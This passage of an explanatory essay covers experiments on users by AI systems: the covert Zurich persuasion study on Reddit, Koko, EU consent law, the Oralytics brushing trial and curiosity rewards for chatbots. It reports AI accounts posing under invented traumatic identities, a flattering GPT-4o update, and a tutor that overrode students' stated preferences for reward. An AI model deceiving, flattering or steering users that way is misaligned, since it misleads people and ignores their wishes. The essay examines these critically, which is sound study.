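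The committee may also have reviewed a different plan from the one the researchers carried out. *We can't tell if we're being persuaded* (Alpert and Adams, 2025) points out that they switched to personalised replies without asking for approval again.

### What became of the results

The researchers wrote to the forum's moderators on March 17, 2025, after collecting their data. The moderators complained to the university and asked it to block publication. The university responded that the project "yields important insights" and that the risks were minimal, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning but would not block publication.

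The moderators told the forum about the study on April 26. Within days, Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called it "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands. Reddit banned all 34 accounts. According to Alpert and Adams, it had already caught 21 of them during the study, although the researchers wrote that no forum member had suspected AI.

The researchers apologised, decided not to publish and permanently stopped using their data. The university promised stricter reviews and said its committee would consult online communities before future experiments.

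The main findings are still public. Retraction Watch kept a copy of the draft, and Reddit allowed the moderators to release the AI comments, which let Jaidka and Ahmed study them. But the released comments aren't labeled by type of reply, so outsiders can't use them to check the comparison between the three types.

### Did the study need secrecy?

The researchers argued that earlier studies of AI persuasion took place in artificial settings, often with paid participants who knew they were being observed. They told the moderators that revealing the use of AI would have made the study "unfeasible", and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules. This argument has some force, because people may judge a reply differently if they know that AI wrote it, and a propagandist would not disclose that AI wrote their posts.

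At most, though, the argument justifies hiding which replies came from AI. It doesn't explain why the accounts had to invent traumas, and a test without false identities would have been a cleaner measure of how well the AI argues. Michelle Meyer's defence of low-risk A/B tests wouldn't cover the invented traumas either, since inventing them would be unacceptable as a regular policy.

Critics also disputed the university's view of the risks. The information scientist Casey Fiesler wrote that deceiving people without their consent is not "low risk". The research director of Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab feared that members would stop trusting that they were debating people. That would harm all the forum's users, including those who never received an AI reply.

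The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion using a downloaded copy of the forum's posts. OpenAI's models wrote replies to old posts, and recruited raters compared them with human replies, so nobody on the forum received an AI message. But the raters were judging arguments about someone else's opinion, so their scores measure how persuasive a reply seems, not whether it changes the mind of the person who holds the view.

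Other researchers have measured real changes of mind in people who consented to be studied. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), researchers randomly matched participants with AI or human persuaders for live conversations. This is a fairer comparison than one between carefully selected AI replies and whatever people happened to post. In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025) found that a bot that disclosed it was an AI can also be useful in online debate.

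*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports the field experiment that most closely tests the claim about realism. The researchers recruited 3,160 US voters to use a custom-built chatbot for everyday tasks. The voters gave informed consent, knowing they might encounter persuasive information, but the researchers kept the chatbot's instructions secret. After four weeks of normal use, the chatbot began arguing against 1,422 participants' views on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation.

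| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in attitude (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |

The hidden attempts had little effect partly because basic income rarely came up. Even after the researchers added features to encourage conversations about the economy, 40% of the people in the hidden-persuasion group never saw it mentioned. People in this group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group did, and were slightly less willing to keep using it.

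The experiment shows that researchers can get people's general consent to hidden persuasion and still keep the details secret for weeks. But only 4,423 of the 4.97 million voters they invited enrolled, so the participants may have been unusual, and the warning may have made them more cautious. Everyone received the warning, so the experiment can't measure its effect. Asking for consent probably makes a study somewhat less realistic, but calling it "unfeasible" seems too strong.

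The Zurich researchers could also have asked the moderators first. The moderators told Retraction Watch that they were happy to help researchers who approached them in advance, though they might well have refused to allow secret AI accounts.

### Koko's test of AI in peer support

A company can run a similar test without a university. Koko runs an online service where people who are struggling can get support from other users. In January 2023 its cofounder Rob Morris announced on Twitter that Koko had used GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to help support about 4,000 people. The model drafted replies, which the person offering support could edit before sending.

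Morris wrote that people rated the AI-assisted messages higher than messages written by humans alone, and that response times fell by half. Koko still withdrew the feature. Morris explained that once people learned a machine had helped write the messages, "it didn't work".

Many readers took this to mean that Koko had experimented on distressed people without telling them. Morris replied that the feature was optional and that everyone knew about it while it was live. If so, Koko told its users far more than the Zurich researchers told the Reddit users. But Koko decided what to disclose and whether the test was safe without involving a university committee. A bad reply can also do more harm to people seeking emotional support than to people debating teachers' pay.

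### The European Union's consent rule

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires consent for some tests of AI on people. Its *Article 60* covers real-world tests of "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes AI for recruitment. A developer must get the national regulator to approve a plan for the test, although in many countries 30 days of silence counts as approval. The test can last up to six months, and the developer can extend it by another six.

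Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61*, a law firm's copy of the consent rule, lists what the developer must explain before people agree to take part:

- the purpose of the test and any inconvenience it may cause
- the conditions of the test and how long each person's part will last
- the right to refuse or withdraw at any time, without giving a reason and without suffering for it
- how to have the AI's predictions, recommendations or decisions reversed or disregarded
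- the test's registration number and a contact for more information.

A firm that wanted to test the résumé-screening tool with an exploration bonus before selling it would presumably need the job applicants' consent, and applicants could not be disadvantaged for refusing. But Article 61 applies only before a system goes on the market, so it would not require anyone to ask applicants for consent if the tool continued exploring after its release.

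The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the EU AI Act on July 27, 2026. It extended Article 60 to high-risk AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. A new *Article 60a* lets member states allow tests of high-risk AI in other products, such as vehicles.

The amendment also postponed most duties for stand-alone high-risk systems to December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products to August 2028. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that the postponed duties are in Chapter III of the Act. Articles 60 and 61 are in Chapter VI, so they appear to have applied since the original date, August 2, 2026.

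### The ban on harmful manipulation

The Act's ban on harmful manipulation has applied since February 2, 2025. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amendment, confirms that the existing bans remain in force and that fines can reach €35 million or 7% of turnover.

Article 5 forbids AI that uses subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques if they seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to.

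The Zurich accounts' invented identities were clearly deceptive. Significant harm would be harder to prove for someone who had only changed their mind about teachers' pay than for a real survivor of abuse who was distressed by a false story. The Act also exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research, so the ban might not cover an academic study at all.

A separate rule, Article 50, requires developers to make sure people know they are interacting with AI unless this is obvious. It does not require developers to reveal that the AI is running an experiment.

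### The United States

The Common Rule does not cover most companies' tests of their own products, as the Facebook case showed. The DETOUR Act would have filled much of this gap for platforms with more than 100 million monthly users. It would have required them to get informed consent before dividing people into groups for behavioural experiments, and to set up independent review boards for such research. Senators Mark Warner and Deb Fischer introduced the bill in 2019, and its supporters reintroduced it in 2021 and 2023, but Congress did not pass any of the three versions.

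Some states have passed narrower laws about chatbots. California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to tell people they are talking to AI if they might otherwise believe it is a person. Like Article 50, this requirement is about whether people know they are talking to AI, so an operator can comply with it and still test different advice on different users.

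### A chatbot that experiments with its advice

Suppose a company's chatbot recommends the untried back-pain remedy to 2% of the people who ask, in order to learn from their results. None of these rules clearly requires the company to get those people's consent first. A general-purpose chatbot is not usually a high-risk system, and if it is already on the market, Articles 60 and 61 do not apply.

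The ban on manipulation probably doesn't apply either, if the only harm is a 50% chance of relief instead of 60%. The ban would be more likely to apply if the chatbot invented a patient's recovery to persuade people to try the remedy, or if the remedy were dangerous. If the company sold the chatbot as a medical device, it might count as high-risk, and a test before release would then require consent.

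Companies test changes to chatbots on their users. In April 2025, OpenAI tried an update to its model GPT-4o on a small group before releasing it to everyone. OpenAI later wrote that these users had seemed to like the update, but the company withdrew it within days of the full release because the model had become excessively flattering. The early test had measured whether people liked the answers, not whether the advice was good for them.

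Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could detect hidden persuasion by sending a chatbot the same questions over time and looking for a political slant. Exploration would be harder to detect this way because a chatbot's answers vary anyway. An auditor who got two different recommendations for back pain could not tell whether one was an experiment.

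## A toothbrushing app that explored with consent

Oralytics is a phone app that encourages people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth. In the Oralytics trial, a learning algorithm decided when to send participants prompts. The participants had agreed to be in an experiment, whereas people who use a commercial chatbot may have no way of telling whether its advice is one. The US National Institutes of Health funded the work, so the trial needed ethics review and consent. The institutional review board at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) approved the protocol and the consent procedure.

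*A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial with 79 patients from UCLA dental clinics that ran from September 2023 to July 2024. Each patient received an electric toothbrush that recorded their brushing for 70 days. Twice a day, about an hour before the patient usually brushed, the algorithm decided whether to send a prompt, for a total of 140 decisions per person. Some prompts gave feedback on earlier brushing, and others offered a quiz question or a gift for the patient or a favourite charity.

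In *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions*, Trella, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) report that participants had to be adults with at least 16 teeth, a smartphone and home Wi-Fi, and had to consent to ten weeks of automatic recording. Their list of requirements does not include the consent form's description of the algorithm, so it is unclear how much participants knew about its random choices.

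### A reward for brushing

The algorithm got no bonus for information. Its reward after each decision, in seconds, was

reward = brushing score − burden cost

The brushing score is the time spent brushing minus the time spent pressing too hard, capped at 180 seconds. A missed session scores zero, and 48% of sessions in the trial scored zero.

The burden cost applies only when the algorithm sends a prompt. It accounts for the possibility that too many prompts might lead people to ignore later ones, since the algorithm otherwise considers only the next brushing session. In *Oralytics Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024) set the cost at 80 seconds for people who had recently averaged more than 111 seconds of brushing and had received prompts at more than half of recent decisions. They added 40 seconds for anyone who had received prompts at more than 80% of recent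 decisions. Suppose someone who averages 120 seconds and has received prompts at 60% of recent decisions gets another prompt and brushes for 130 seconds. The reward is 50, compared with 120 if the algorithm had sent nothing and the person had brushed as usual.

These penalties were partly guesswork. A pilot with nine people suggested that no penalty was necessary, but it also suggested that prompts made people brush worse, which the researchers considered nonsensical. They therefore reduced both penalties from 100 instead of dropping them.

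### From an estimate to a random choice

The algorithm worked in five steps:

1. It summarised the person's situation: morning or evening, brushing over the past week, prompts over the past week, and whether the person had opened the app the day before.
2. It estimated the *advantage* of a prompt, which is the expected reward with a prompt minus the expected reward without one. The estimate came from a Bayesian linear model, which adds up a weighted contribution from each fact and keeps a range of plausible values for each weight.
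3. It converted the advantage into a probability of sending a prompt.
4. It drew at random with that probability.
5. Every Sunday, it updated the weights with the results from all participants.

For the third step, ordinary Thompson sampling would use the probability that the advantage is above zero. Oralytics used *smooth posterior sampling*, which replaces the sharp cut-off at zero with a curve. If x is the advantage in seconds, the curve is

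ρ(x) = 0.2 + 0.6 / (1 + 5e^(−0.515x))

The algorithm averaged this over all the plausible values of x. (The paper's text gives 3 in place of the 5, but that would produce a probability of 35% at zero, not the 30% it states.) If the algorithm were certain of the advantage, the probabilities would be:

| Advantage of a prompt | Probability of sending it |
|---|---|
| −5 seconds | 21% |
| 0 seconds | 30% |
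| 5 seconds | 63% |
| 10 seconds | 78% |

With a sharp cut-off and no uncertainty in the estimated advantage, the algorithm would jump from never sending a prompt to always sending one as that advantage crossed zero. Small differences in the data could then lead two runs of the same trial to treat people very differently. The smooth curve makes the probabilities more repeatable.

Uncertainty pulls the probability towards the middle. On a new participant's first morning, the estimated advantage starts at zero, give or take about 51 seconds, which gives a 49% chance of a prompt.

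All participants shared one model, because 140 noisy results are too few to learn much about one person. With this *pooling*, earlier participants' results shaped the prompts that later ones received. The first participants gained least, because the algorithm relied on the pilot's estimates until the first Sunday after the fifteenth person had started. The researchers expected reaching that point to take about five weeks. When Trella and colleagues later simulated the trial 500 times, the average brushing score was only slightly higher with pooling (69.7 seconds per session) than with a separate model for each person (69.4 seconds).

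### Limits of 20% and 80%

The algorithm kept the probability of a prompt between 20% and 80%, however certain its estimates became. If it estimated with certainty that a prompt always added 20 seconds of brushing, it would still withhold the prompt at 20% of decisions, or 28 out of 140. The participant would lose about nine minutes of brushing over ten weeks, during which the average participant's brushing scores added up to about 160 minutes. If it estimated with certainty that prompts did nothing, it would still send one at 30% of decisions, so the participant would get about 42 useless prompts, or three every five days.

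Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials*, give valid analysis afterwards as one reason for forcing the algorithm to explore. The trial's main question was whether prompts improve brushing, and if the algorithm always sent them to poor brushers in the evening, nobody could tell how those people would have brushed without them. Extreme probabilities also require more data. Estimating a prompt's effect as precisely as with a 50% chance of sending it takes about 1.6 times as many decisions at 80%, and 25 times as many at 99%.

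The other reason is continued learning. A prompt that helps in the first week may irritate users by the eighth, and the algorithm can detect the change only if it keeps trying both options.

Too many prompts could still burden people or make them drop out, and too few could deprive them of the benefit. The penalty for burden and the shape of the curve both reduced the risk of sending too many. An algorithm that was certain of its estimate would send a prompt more than half the time only if the advantage was above about three seconds. Staff also checked every day how many prompts each person got.

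Users were protected mainly because neither option could do much harm. The same limits would be hard to defend for back-pain remedies, because one patient in five would get a treatment despite good evidence against it in the algorithm's data. Trella and colleagues note that when a treatment, such as a drug, can have side effects, researchers restrict the options based on the patient's current state.

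### What went wrong during the trial

The researchers had to register the algorithm's rules in advance and wanted to avoid improvised changes, so they also planned how to handle failures.

The app could receive new decisions only when the participant opened it, so each morning the system prepared a schedule for the next 70 days. It used current information for that day and partly outdated information for the rest of the first two weeks. After that, it used a 50% chance of a prompt. If someone did not open the app for five days, staff sent a text message, and they phoned if another five days passed.

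| Problem | Dates | People affected | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| The algorithm's server went down | November 16–17, 2023 | 23 | Use the last schedule on the phone |
| The algorithm's server went down | January 24–25, 2024 | 24 | Use the last schedule on the phone |
| The system failed to read its database | October 30 and November 17, 2023; February 21, 2024 | 1, 1 and 5 | Send each prompt with a 50% chance |
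| Data on app use did not arrive | November 25–30 and December 15–16, 2023 | 1 each time | Leave the affected data out of the updates |

The team graded problems by severity. "Red" problems harm participants' experience or the scientific value of the data, "yellow" ones stop the algorithm from learning or choosing properly, and "green" ones only need documenting. All the problems in the table were yellow, and Trella and colleagues report no red ones.

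That record makes the trial look better than it was. An engineering fault made the data from seven of the 79 participants unusable, which seems to fit the definition of red. Early in the trial, another component did not wait long enough for the algorithm's schedules and sent some participants blank ones. No automatic alarm caught this because the algorithm was working. Staff noticed on a dashboard that few people had prompts scheduled, and the team classed the problem as green.

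The same researchers describe a problem in MiWaves, a 30-day trial of an app meant to help 122 young adults use less cannabis. On the first day, staff removed some fraudulent participants but the algorithm did not register the change, and the algorithm gave one person the decision meant for another. The team fixed this within a day. MiWaves rewarded its algorithm for engagement with the app, not for lower cannabis use, on the assumption that engagement would lead to lower use.

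### Had the algorithm learned anything?

By the end of the trial, the algorithm estimated that prompts worked in some situations and not in others. But random choices can produce convincing trends even when there is nothing to learn. To check for this, Trella and colleagues built a simulated copy of each of the 72 participants with usable data. They picked a situation, removed any benefit of prompting in it, and simulated the whole trial 500 times. If the real estimates resembled the simulated ones, the apparent learning was probably due to chance.

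They tested 16 situations and highlighted three:

| Time | Recent brushing score | Recent decisions with a prompt | Opened the app the day before | Algorithm's estimate | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evening | 28 seconds | 20% | No | Prompt helps | Probably real |
| Morning | 100 seconds | 45% | Yes | Prompt does not help | Probably real |
| Morning | 28 seconds | 45% | No | Prompt helps | Probably chance |

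In the third situation, the estimated advantage rose as the trial went on, as it would if the algorithm were learning. The simulations contained no advantage, yet they produced very similar estimates.

This is reasonable evidence that the algorithm learned something. But the simulated participants were based on the same data as the estimates being tested, and the simulation assumed that a prompt could never make brushing worse. With 16 situations, one or two might also pass by luck. The check doesn't show that learning improved anyone's brushing, let alone their teeth. Every participant had the app, so there was no comparison group without it, and the researchers left the main question about the effect of prompts to a separate analysis.

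### HeartSteps and the next trial

Oralytics borrowed its reward model from HeartSteps, an app that encourages physical activity. The HeartSteps algorithm, which Peng Liao and colleagues described in 2019, decided five times a day whether to suggest activity, and its reward depended on how many steps the person took in the next half hour. It learned about each user separately, whereas Oralytics, with only two decisions a day, pooled everyone's data. Both apps explored with options that burdened a participant with little more than an unwanted notification. The check for chance learning also came from work on HeartSteps, where individual users' results could look like successful personalisation by chance.

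Trella and colleagues expected a second Oralytics trial, with a control group, to start in spring 2025, but it appears to have started later. Tundra Space's *Personalized Digital Behavior Change Interventions to Optimize Oral Hygiene Behaviors*, a copy of the registry entry, gives a start date of January 2026 and a planned enrolment of 230. The trial is due to finish in September 2027. Everyone will use the toothbrush and an app that records their brushing, but only one group will get the coaching. Veeva's *Personalized Digital Coaching for Oral Hygiene Adherence* adds that the algorithm will adjust the timing, frequency and content of the prompts, and that the researchers will measure brushing over 19 weeks. The comparison should show whether the coaching as a whole works. To isolate the benefit of the algorithm's learning, the researchers would need another group that received the same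 prompts on a fixed or random schedule.

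## Chatbots trained to learn about their users

The toothbrushing algorithm's reward came from users' brushing, and it explored only to find out when prompts worked. In *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a chatbot tutor with an extra reward for learning what kind of student it was teaching.

This bonus is added to *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a common way of training chatbots to give answers that people like. People compare two answers and choose the better one. A *reward model* learns to predict their choices, and training adjusts the chatbot towards answers that the reward model scores highly. A multi-turn version scores whole conversations. But the scores reflect what people like in general, so the training does little to reward the chatbot for finding out what a particular user wants. Many methods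 of personalising a chatbot depend on a long history with the user, which new users do not have.

### A hidden type and a classifier's belief

In the tutoring test, a language model plays the student. Each simulated student prefers to learn either from stories or from hands-on activities, and the tutor has to infer which from the conversation.

A separate model, the *classifier*, reads the conversation so far and assigns a probability to each type. Together, these probabilities are its *belief*. With two types, it might start at 50% for each and move to 80% for stories after the student asks for an example about a real person. Because the researchers wrote the student's true type into the simulation, they can reward the tutor based on how the classifier's belief in that type changes.

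Suppose this belief starts at 0.5 and then goes to 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9 over three turns. A reward for *improvement* equals the increase at each turn, so the tutor gets 0.3, 0.1 and 0, for a total of 0.4. A reward for *accuracy* equals the belief minus 0.5, the value of a blind guess, so the tutor gets 0.3, 0.4 and 0.4, for a total of 1.1. If the conversation continues with the belief at 0.9, the tutor gets no more reward for improvement but another 0.4 per turn for accuracy. Ten turns in which it learns nothing new would add 4 to its accuracy reward, ten times the total improvement reward for discovering the type.

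The classifier can also settle on the wrong type, so that its belief in the true type falls from 0.5 to 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 over three turns. The table compares the totals in the two cases, where b is the belief in the true type after a turn and b′ is the belief before it.

| Reward | Payment per turn | Total if the classifier is right | Total if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement | b − b′ | 0.40 | −0.40 |
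| Logarithmic improvement | log₂ b − log₂ b′ | 0.85 | −2.32 |
| Accuracy | b − 0.5 | 1.10 | −1.10 |
| Fall in entropy | Bits of uncertainty removed | 0.53 | 0.53 |

*Entropy* measures how uncertain the classifier is, whether or not it is right. Assigning 90% probability to stories gives the same entropy as assigning 90% to hands-on activities, so an entropy reward is the same for a confident mistake as for an equally confident correct answer.

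The accuracy and improvement rewards both require the user's true type, which a company with live users would not have unless it relied on them to report their preferences. The company could calculate entropy from the classifier's output alone, so entropy is the easiest of these rewards to use outside a simulation.

### Why a reward for improvement should change nothing

Paying for improvement looks like a strong incentive to investigate the student. Yet under a theorem about *reward shaping*, it need not change which behaviour is best. Let R be the ordinary reward for the conversation and let Φ be any bounded function of the classifier's belief. Let γ be the discount factor, a number below 1 that sets how much a reward on the next turn counts compared with one now. If training replaces R with

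R + γΦ(belief after the turn) − Φ(belief before the turn)

then whatever policy was best for R is still best.

In the proof, each turn adds a term for the new belief, and the next turn subtracts it. Over an endless conversation, these terms cancel, leaving only the term for the starting belief, which the tutor cannot affect.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and Φ is the belief in the true type. In the example, the tutor's reward is 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.22 on the first turn and 0.01 on the second. The belief then stays at 0.9, so the reward on each later turn is 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.09. The discounted total is −0.5. A tutor that learns nothing about the student receives −0.05 on every turn, and its discounted total is also −0.5. The tutor that learns the type receives more reward on the first two turns and less on every turn after that.

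In practice the tutor's behaviour can still change, because the theorem is about the best possible policy, which training seldom finds. Training samples a limited number of conversations and reinforces what scored well. If the only score is for the whole conversation, it doesn't show that an early question about the student's preferences made the lesson work. A reward right after the question makes the habit of asking easier to learn.

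Real conversations also end. In the three-turn example, with no discounting, the tutor that discovers the type finishes with 0.4 and the tutor that learns nothing finishes with 0. The theorem would hold exactly only if the last turn subtracted that 0.4. Otherwise the tutor has a real incentive to learn the type even when that doesn't help the lesson. This incentive is limited because the belief can't rise above 1, so the total can't exceed 0.5. The accuracy reward has no such limit as long as the tutor can keep the student talking.

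### Better personalisation, and sometimes worse conversations

Wan and colleagues compared their tutors with one trained by ordinary multi-turn RLHF. An AI judge read the conversations and picked the better tutor, once for personalisation and once for conversation quality. A score of 50% would mean the two tutors were equally good.

| Curiosity reward | Preferred for personalisation | Preferred for conversation quality |
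|---|---|---|
| Improvement | 75.25% | 40.25% |
| Logarithmic improvement | 74% | 57.5% |

Both rewards made the tutor much better at adapting to the student. With the plain improvement reward, though, the judge usually rated the conversation as worse. Wan and colleagues write in their abstract that the method maintained conversation quality, which is true only of the logarithmic reward.

The difference between the versions is hard to explain from the formulas. Both reward the same changes in belief and give most of the total reward on the first informative turn. The logarithmic version penalizes a confident mistake more severely, by 2.32 against 0.40 in the example. This may produce better conversations, but that is a guess. The result does suggest that a curiosity reward doesn't have to make a chatbot worse to talk to.

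Rewarding the chatbot for accuracy on every turn made conversations longer, as expected, because each extra turn was another chance for reward. Longer conversations take more of a student's time, but an operator might not see that as a drawback, since many companies treat long conversations as a sign that people like the product.

It is uncertain how far these results apply to real students. The simulated students were language models, each with one of a few fixed preferences, and they could not get bored, change their minds or leave. The judge was another language model, which could check whether a lesson matched the student's type but not whether anyone had learned more from it. The researchers also chose a trait that affects which lesson a student needs. If both types of student needed the same lesson, the curiosity reward for telling them apart would be just as large. The recommender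 in Russo and Van Roy's shopping example similarly collected facts that had no bearing on what to offer.

### "Controlling behavior"

With an entropy reward, the tutor sometimes pressed hands-on lessons on students who had asked for stories. Wan and colleagues call this "controlling behavior".

A tutor can make the classifier certain by finding out what the student prefers, or by running the conversation so that every student looks like the same type. If the tutor keeps proposing experiments and the student goes along with them, the classifier becomes more and more confident that the student is a hands-on learner. A student's request for a story would make the classifier less certain, so the tutor has an incentive to override it. A similar incentive led simulated recommenders to make their users' clicks more predictable.

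Rewards that use the true type discourage this. If the tutor pushes a story lover into experiments and this misleads the classifier, the probability assigned to the student's true type falls and the tutor loses reward. The failure therefore arose because the reward increased with certainty, whether or not the classifier was correct. A curiosity reward can avoid this if someone can check the true type, but that is difficult with live users. A company could calculate the entropy reward without asking users anything, but the tutor trained on that reward learned to ignore what students said.

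A user would have trouble recognising the problem from their own conversation, because a tutor that suggests a hands-on activity to someone who likes stories might have a good teaching reason. The pattern shows up only across many students, when one type of student gets what they want and the other doesn't.

### Choosing which two answers to compare

While the tutor learned about one student at a time, another Google DeepMind team used exploration to learn what people prefer in general. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, March 2026) reported that RLHF needs far fewer human choices if the system selects informative pairs of answers.

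The method works as follows:

1. For each prompt, the language model writes sixteen answers, which can form 120 different pairs.
2. For every pair, 100 reward models each estimate the probability that a person would choose one answer over the other. They share one large network and differ only in small networks attached to its end.
3. The system asks for a choice between the two answers on which these estimates vary most.
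4. After every 64 choices, it updates the reward models and the language model.

An average prediction of 50% can mean that the models all predict an even split or that they disagree. If all 100 models give each answer in a pair a 50% chance, one more choice would reveal almost nothing about which models are right. But if half of them give the first answer a 90% chance and the other half give it 10%, one choice reveals 0.53 bits about which half is right. The untried back-pain remedy was more informative than the familiar one for the same reason.

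The method needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match ordinary "offline" RLHF with 200,000. Offline RLHF collects all its choices on answers from the original model before it starts improving that model. Asghari and colleagues expect the advantage to reach 1,000-fold at a million choices, a figure they got by extending two fitted curves. The experiment had 200,000 training prompts, so the projection extends to five times that number for the new method and 5,000 times that number, or a billion choices, for offline RLHF.

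Selecting informative pairs accounts for only part of the tenfold gain, since a version that picked pairs at random but updated after every 64 choices also did much better than offline RLHF. A reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback made all the choices in place of people. The model in training was a much smaller Gemma with nine billion parameters. The same reward model then judged the finished models on 1,000 new prompts, so the experiment shows that the method quickly learns the reward model's preferences. Real people disagree with one another and get tired, and they may find it hard to make comparisons that are informative in theory.

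An earlier paper from the same group, *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024), found a weakness in this way of exploring when it tested a similar rule called *infomax*. Infomax selects for information whether or not that information helps to find the best answer, so it may keep refining the estimate for an answer that there is already good reason to reject. A rule based on Thompson sampling did better. It draws one of the plausible reward models at random and takes the answer that model scores highest, then draws again for the second answer, so that both have some chance of being the best. The 2026 method returns to choosing by disagreement, but the weakness may matter less there because the language model improves as it learns and poor answers should become rarer among the sixteen.

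### What a live user would lose

Asghari and colleagues give an example in which the prompt asks whether a comment about getting water from vegetables is negative or positive, and tells the model not to give reasons. Their method would choose the answers "positive" and "Neutral." as the most informative pair. The least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment."

Someone who got the uninformative pair would waste a few seconds but come away with a clear answer. With the informative pair, the user has to decide for herself which of two classifications is right, although she had asked the model to classify the comment. "Neutral" was not one of the options in her request.

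Whether this leaves the user worse off depends on whether she can tell which answer is right. Suppose the model's usual answer is right 80% of the time, and the other answer in the pair is right in the remaining 20%. A user who recognises the correct answer will then be right every time instead of 80% of the time, while one who can't tell the answers apart and picks at random will be right only 50% of the time. The users who most need the answer therefore lose the most, and their choices also teach the system the least.

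Seeing both answers at least lets her know that the model is unsure. If the operator showed her only "Neutral", chosen for what her reaction would reveal, she might take it as the model's best judgement.

The two answers in an informative pair do not always conflict. In a second example from the paper, both answers to a question about a 1933 order on gold gave the correct reason and differed only in how they supported it. A user would lose little by reading either one. A bigger problem arises when users cannot check either answer by reading it. If one answer recommends remedy A for back pain and the other recommends remedy B, a click records only which answer sounds better. The system would collect data on persuasiveness rather than on which remedy works, and a user could try the worse treatment.

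### Asking, varying and recommending

These cases mix several kinds of exploration, and the differences between them matter more to the user than the size of the learning reward.

Asking a question is usually the mildest way to gather information. If the back-pain adviser asks a user whether she has tried A before, answering takes her a few seconds and may improve the advice at once, because an earlier failure is a reason to try B. She can see that the adviser is gathering information, and she can decline to answer. Questions can still be intrusive, and rewarding the adviser for every turn can lead it to ask too many.

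Varying an answer means changing its wording, length or explanation to see what people prefer. The adviser might describe A in two ways but recommend it in both. People usually won't know that the answers vary, but most versions serve them about equally well.

Recommending B instead of A to see what happens is different again, because the user acts on the recommendation. Her chance of relief is 0.1 lower, and she can't undo the decision once the weeks have passed. A full fiduciary duty would forbid the recommendation, since everything the adviser knows favours A.

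The boundaries between the three acts can be hard to place. The controlling tutor, for example, began by learning about the student and ended up choosing the lesson. But the acts call for different evidence, so it would be a mistake to use a finding about harmless questions to defend a risky recommendation, or the reverse.

### Curious questions in real conversations

The best evidence on the questions chatbots ask their users comes from *What Makes a Question Curious?* (Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues, October 2026), a study of four public collections of chatbot conversations. The study used an AI classifier to sort the questions. Human annotators agreed with the classifier 92% of the time on whether a question was curious.

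| Collection | Questions to the user | Curious questions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 50,989 | 19,755 | 39% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 159,918 | 33,938 | 21% |
| ShareGPT | 21,462 | 6,190 | 29% |
| OASST1 (people wrote the replies) | 3,116 | 876 | 28% |

The figures are lower, at 17% to 26%, as a share of everything that looked like a question, including quiz items and lines of dialogue in stories.

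A "curious" question here is one that invites the user to explore a subject, such as by asking why something happened, what else might explain it or what the user is assuming. Offers to continue and requests for details needed to finish a task, such as the topic of an essay, are excluded. The chatbot can learn more about the user from the answers to some of these excluded questions than from the answers to curious ones. The table therefore does not measure how often chatbots try to learn about people, and it does not show whether anyone rewarded them for it.

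Users tended to respond to chatbots' curious questions with curiosity. Borah and colleagues matched each curious question with another kind of question asked by a model from the same family on the same broad topic. The user's next message was 12.1 percentage points more likely to show curiosity after the curious question in WildChat, 9.5 points in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 13.7 points in ShareGPT. The difference in OASST1 was small enough to be due to chance.

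This may reflect the conversations more than the questions. Chatbots asked curious questions mostly in discussions of research, arguments and study, where people are likely to be curious anyway. In WildChat, the chatbot's messages with curious questions were much longer than those in the comparison group, even after matching. When the researchers followed a separate sample over five further messages, using a broader measure of curiosity, they found no clear difference at any point.

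They also asked 50 people in the United States to compare three replies to the same message: a direct answer, a routine question and a curious question. People most often preferred the direct answer, but more often picked the curious question as the one that would keep them thinking. Participants were more open to questions when the message asked for advice about a dilemma. Of 93 curious questions, 18 met the researchers' standard for being useful, 39 failed it and participants were divided on the other 36. The direct answer always came first on the page, which could have affected people's choices.

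An operator can get a chatbot to ask more questions by changing its instructions, without a curiosity reward. In a small pilot, GPT-5 mini included a curious question in 1.2% of replies when told to answer directly, 52.5% when told to ask when necessary, and 83.8% when encouraged to be curious. The pilot did not test whether the extra questions helped anyone. The real conversations come from older models such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 2, so the shares in the table may not describe today's chatbots.

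Borah and colleagues warn against using their results to make conversations longer or more engaging for their own sake. The tutors with per-turn accuracy rewards show how easily that could happen unintentionally.

### Advice that leans towards the model's own answer

*Advising or Convincing?* (Pradhan, Fore and colleagues, November 2026) tested the recommendations of six current models on 220 questions without an agreed answer. The questions covered public policy, moral dilemmas, manners, software choices and how far to trust AI.

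The researchers first made each model choose a side, six times per question, and treated its usual choice as its own position. They use the word only for this behaviour, not for a belief. In new conversations, they then asked the model to do one of three things:

- write the strongest argument for a given side
- help a user who leans towards one side think through a question that someone has asked them
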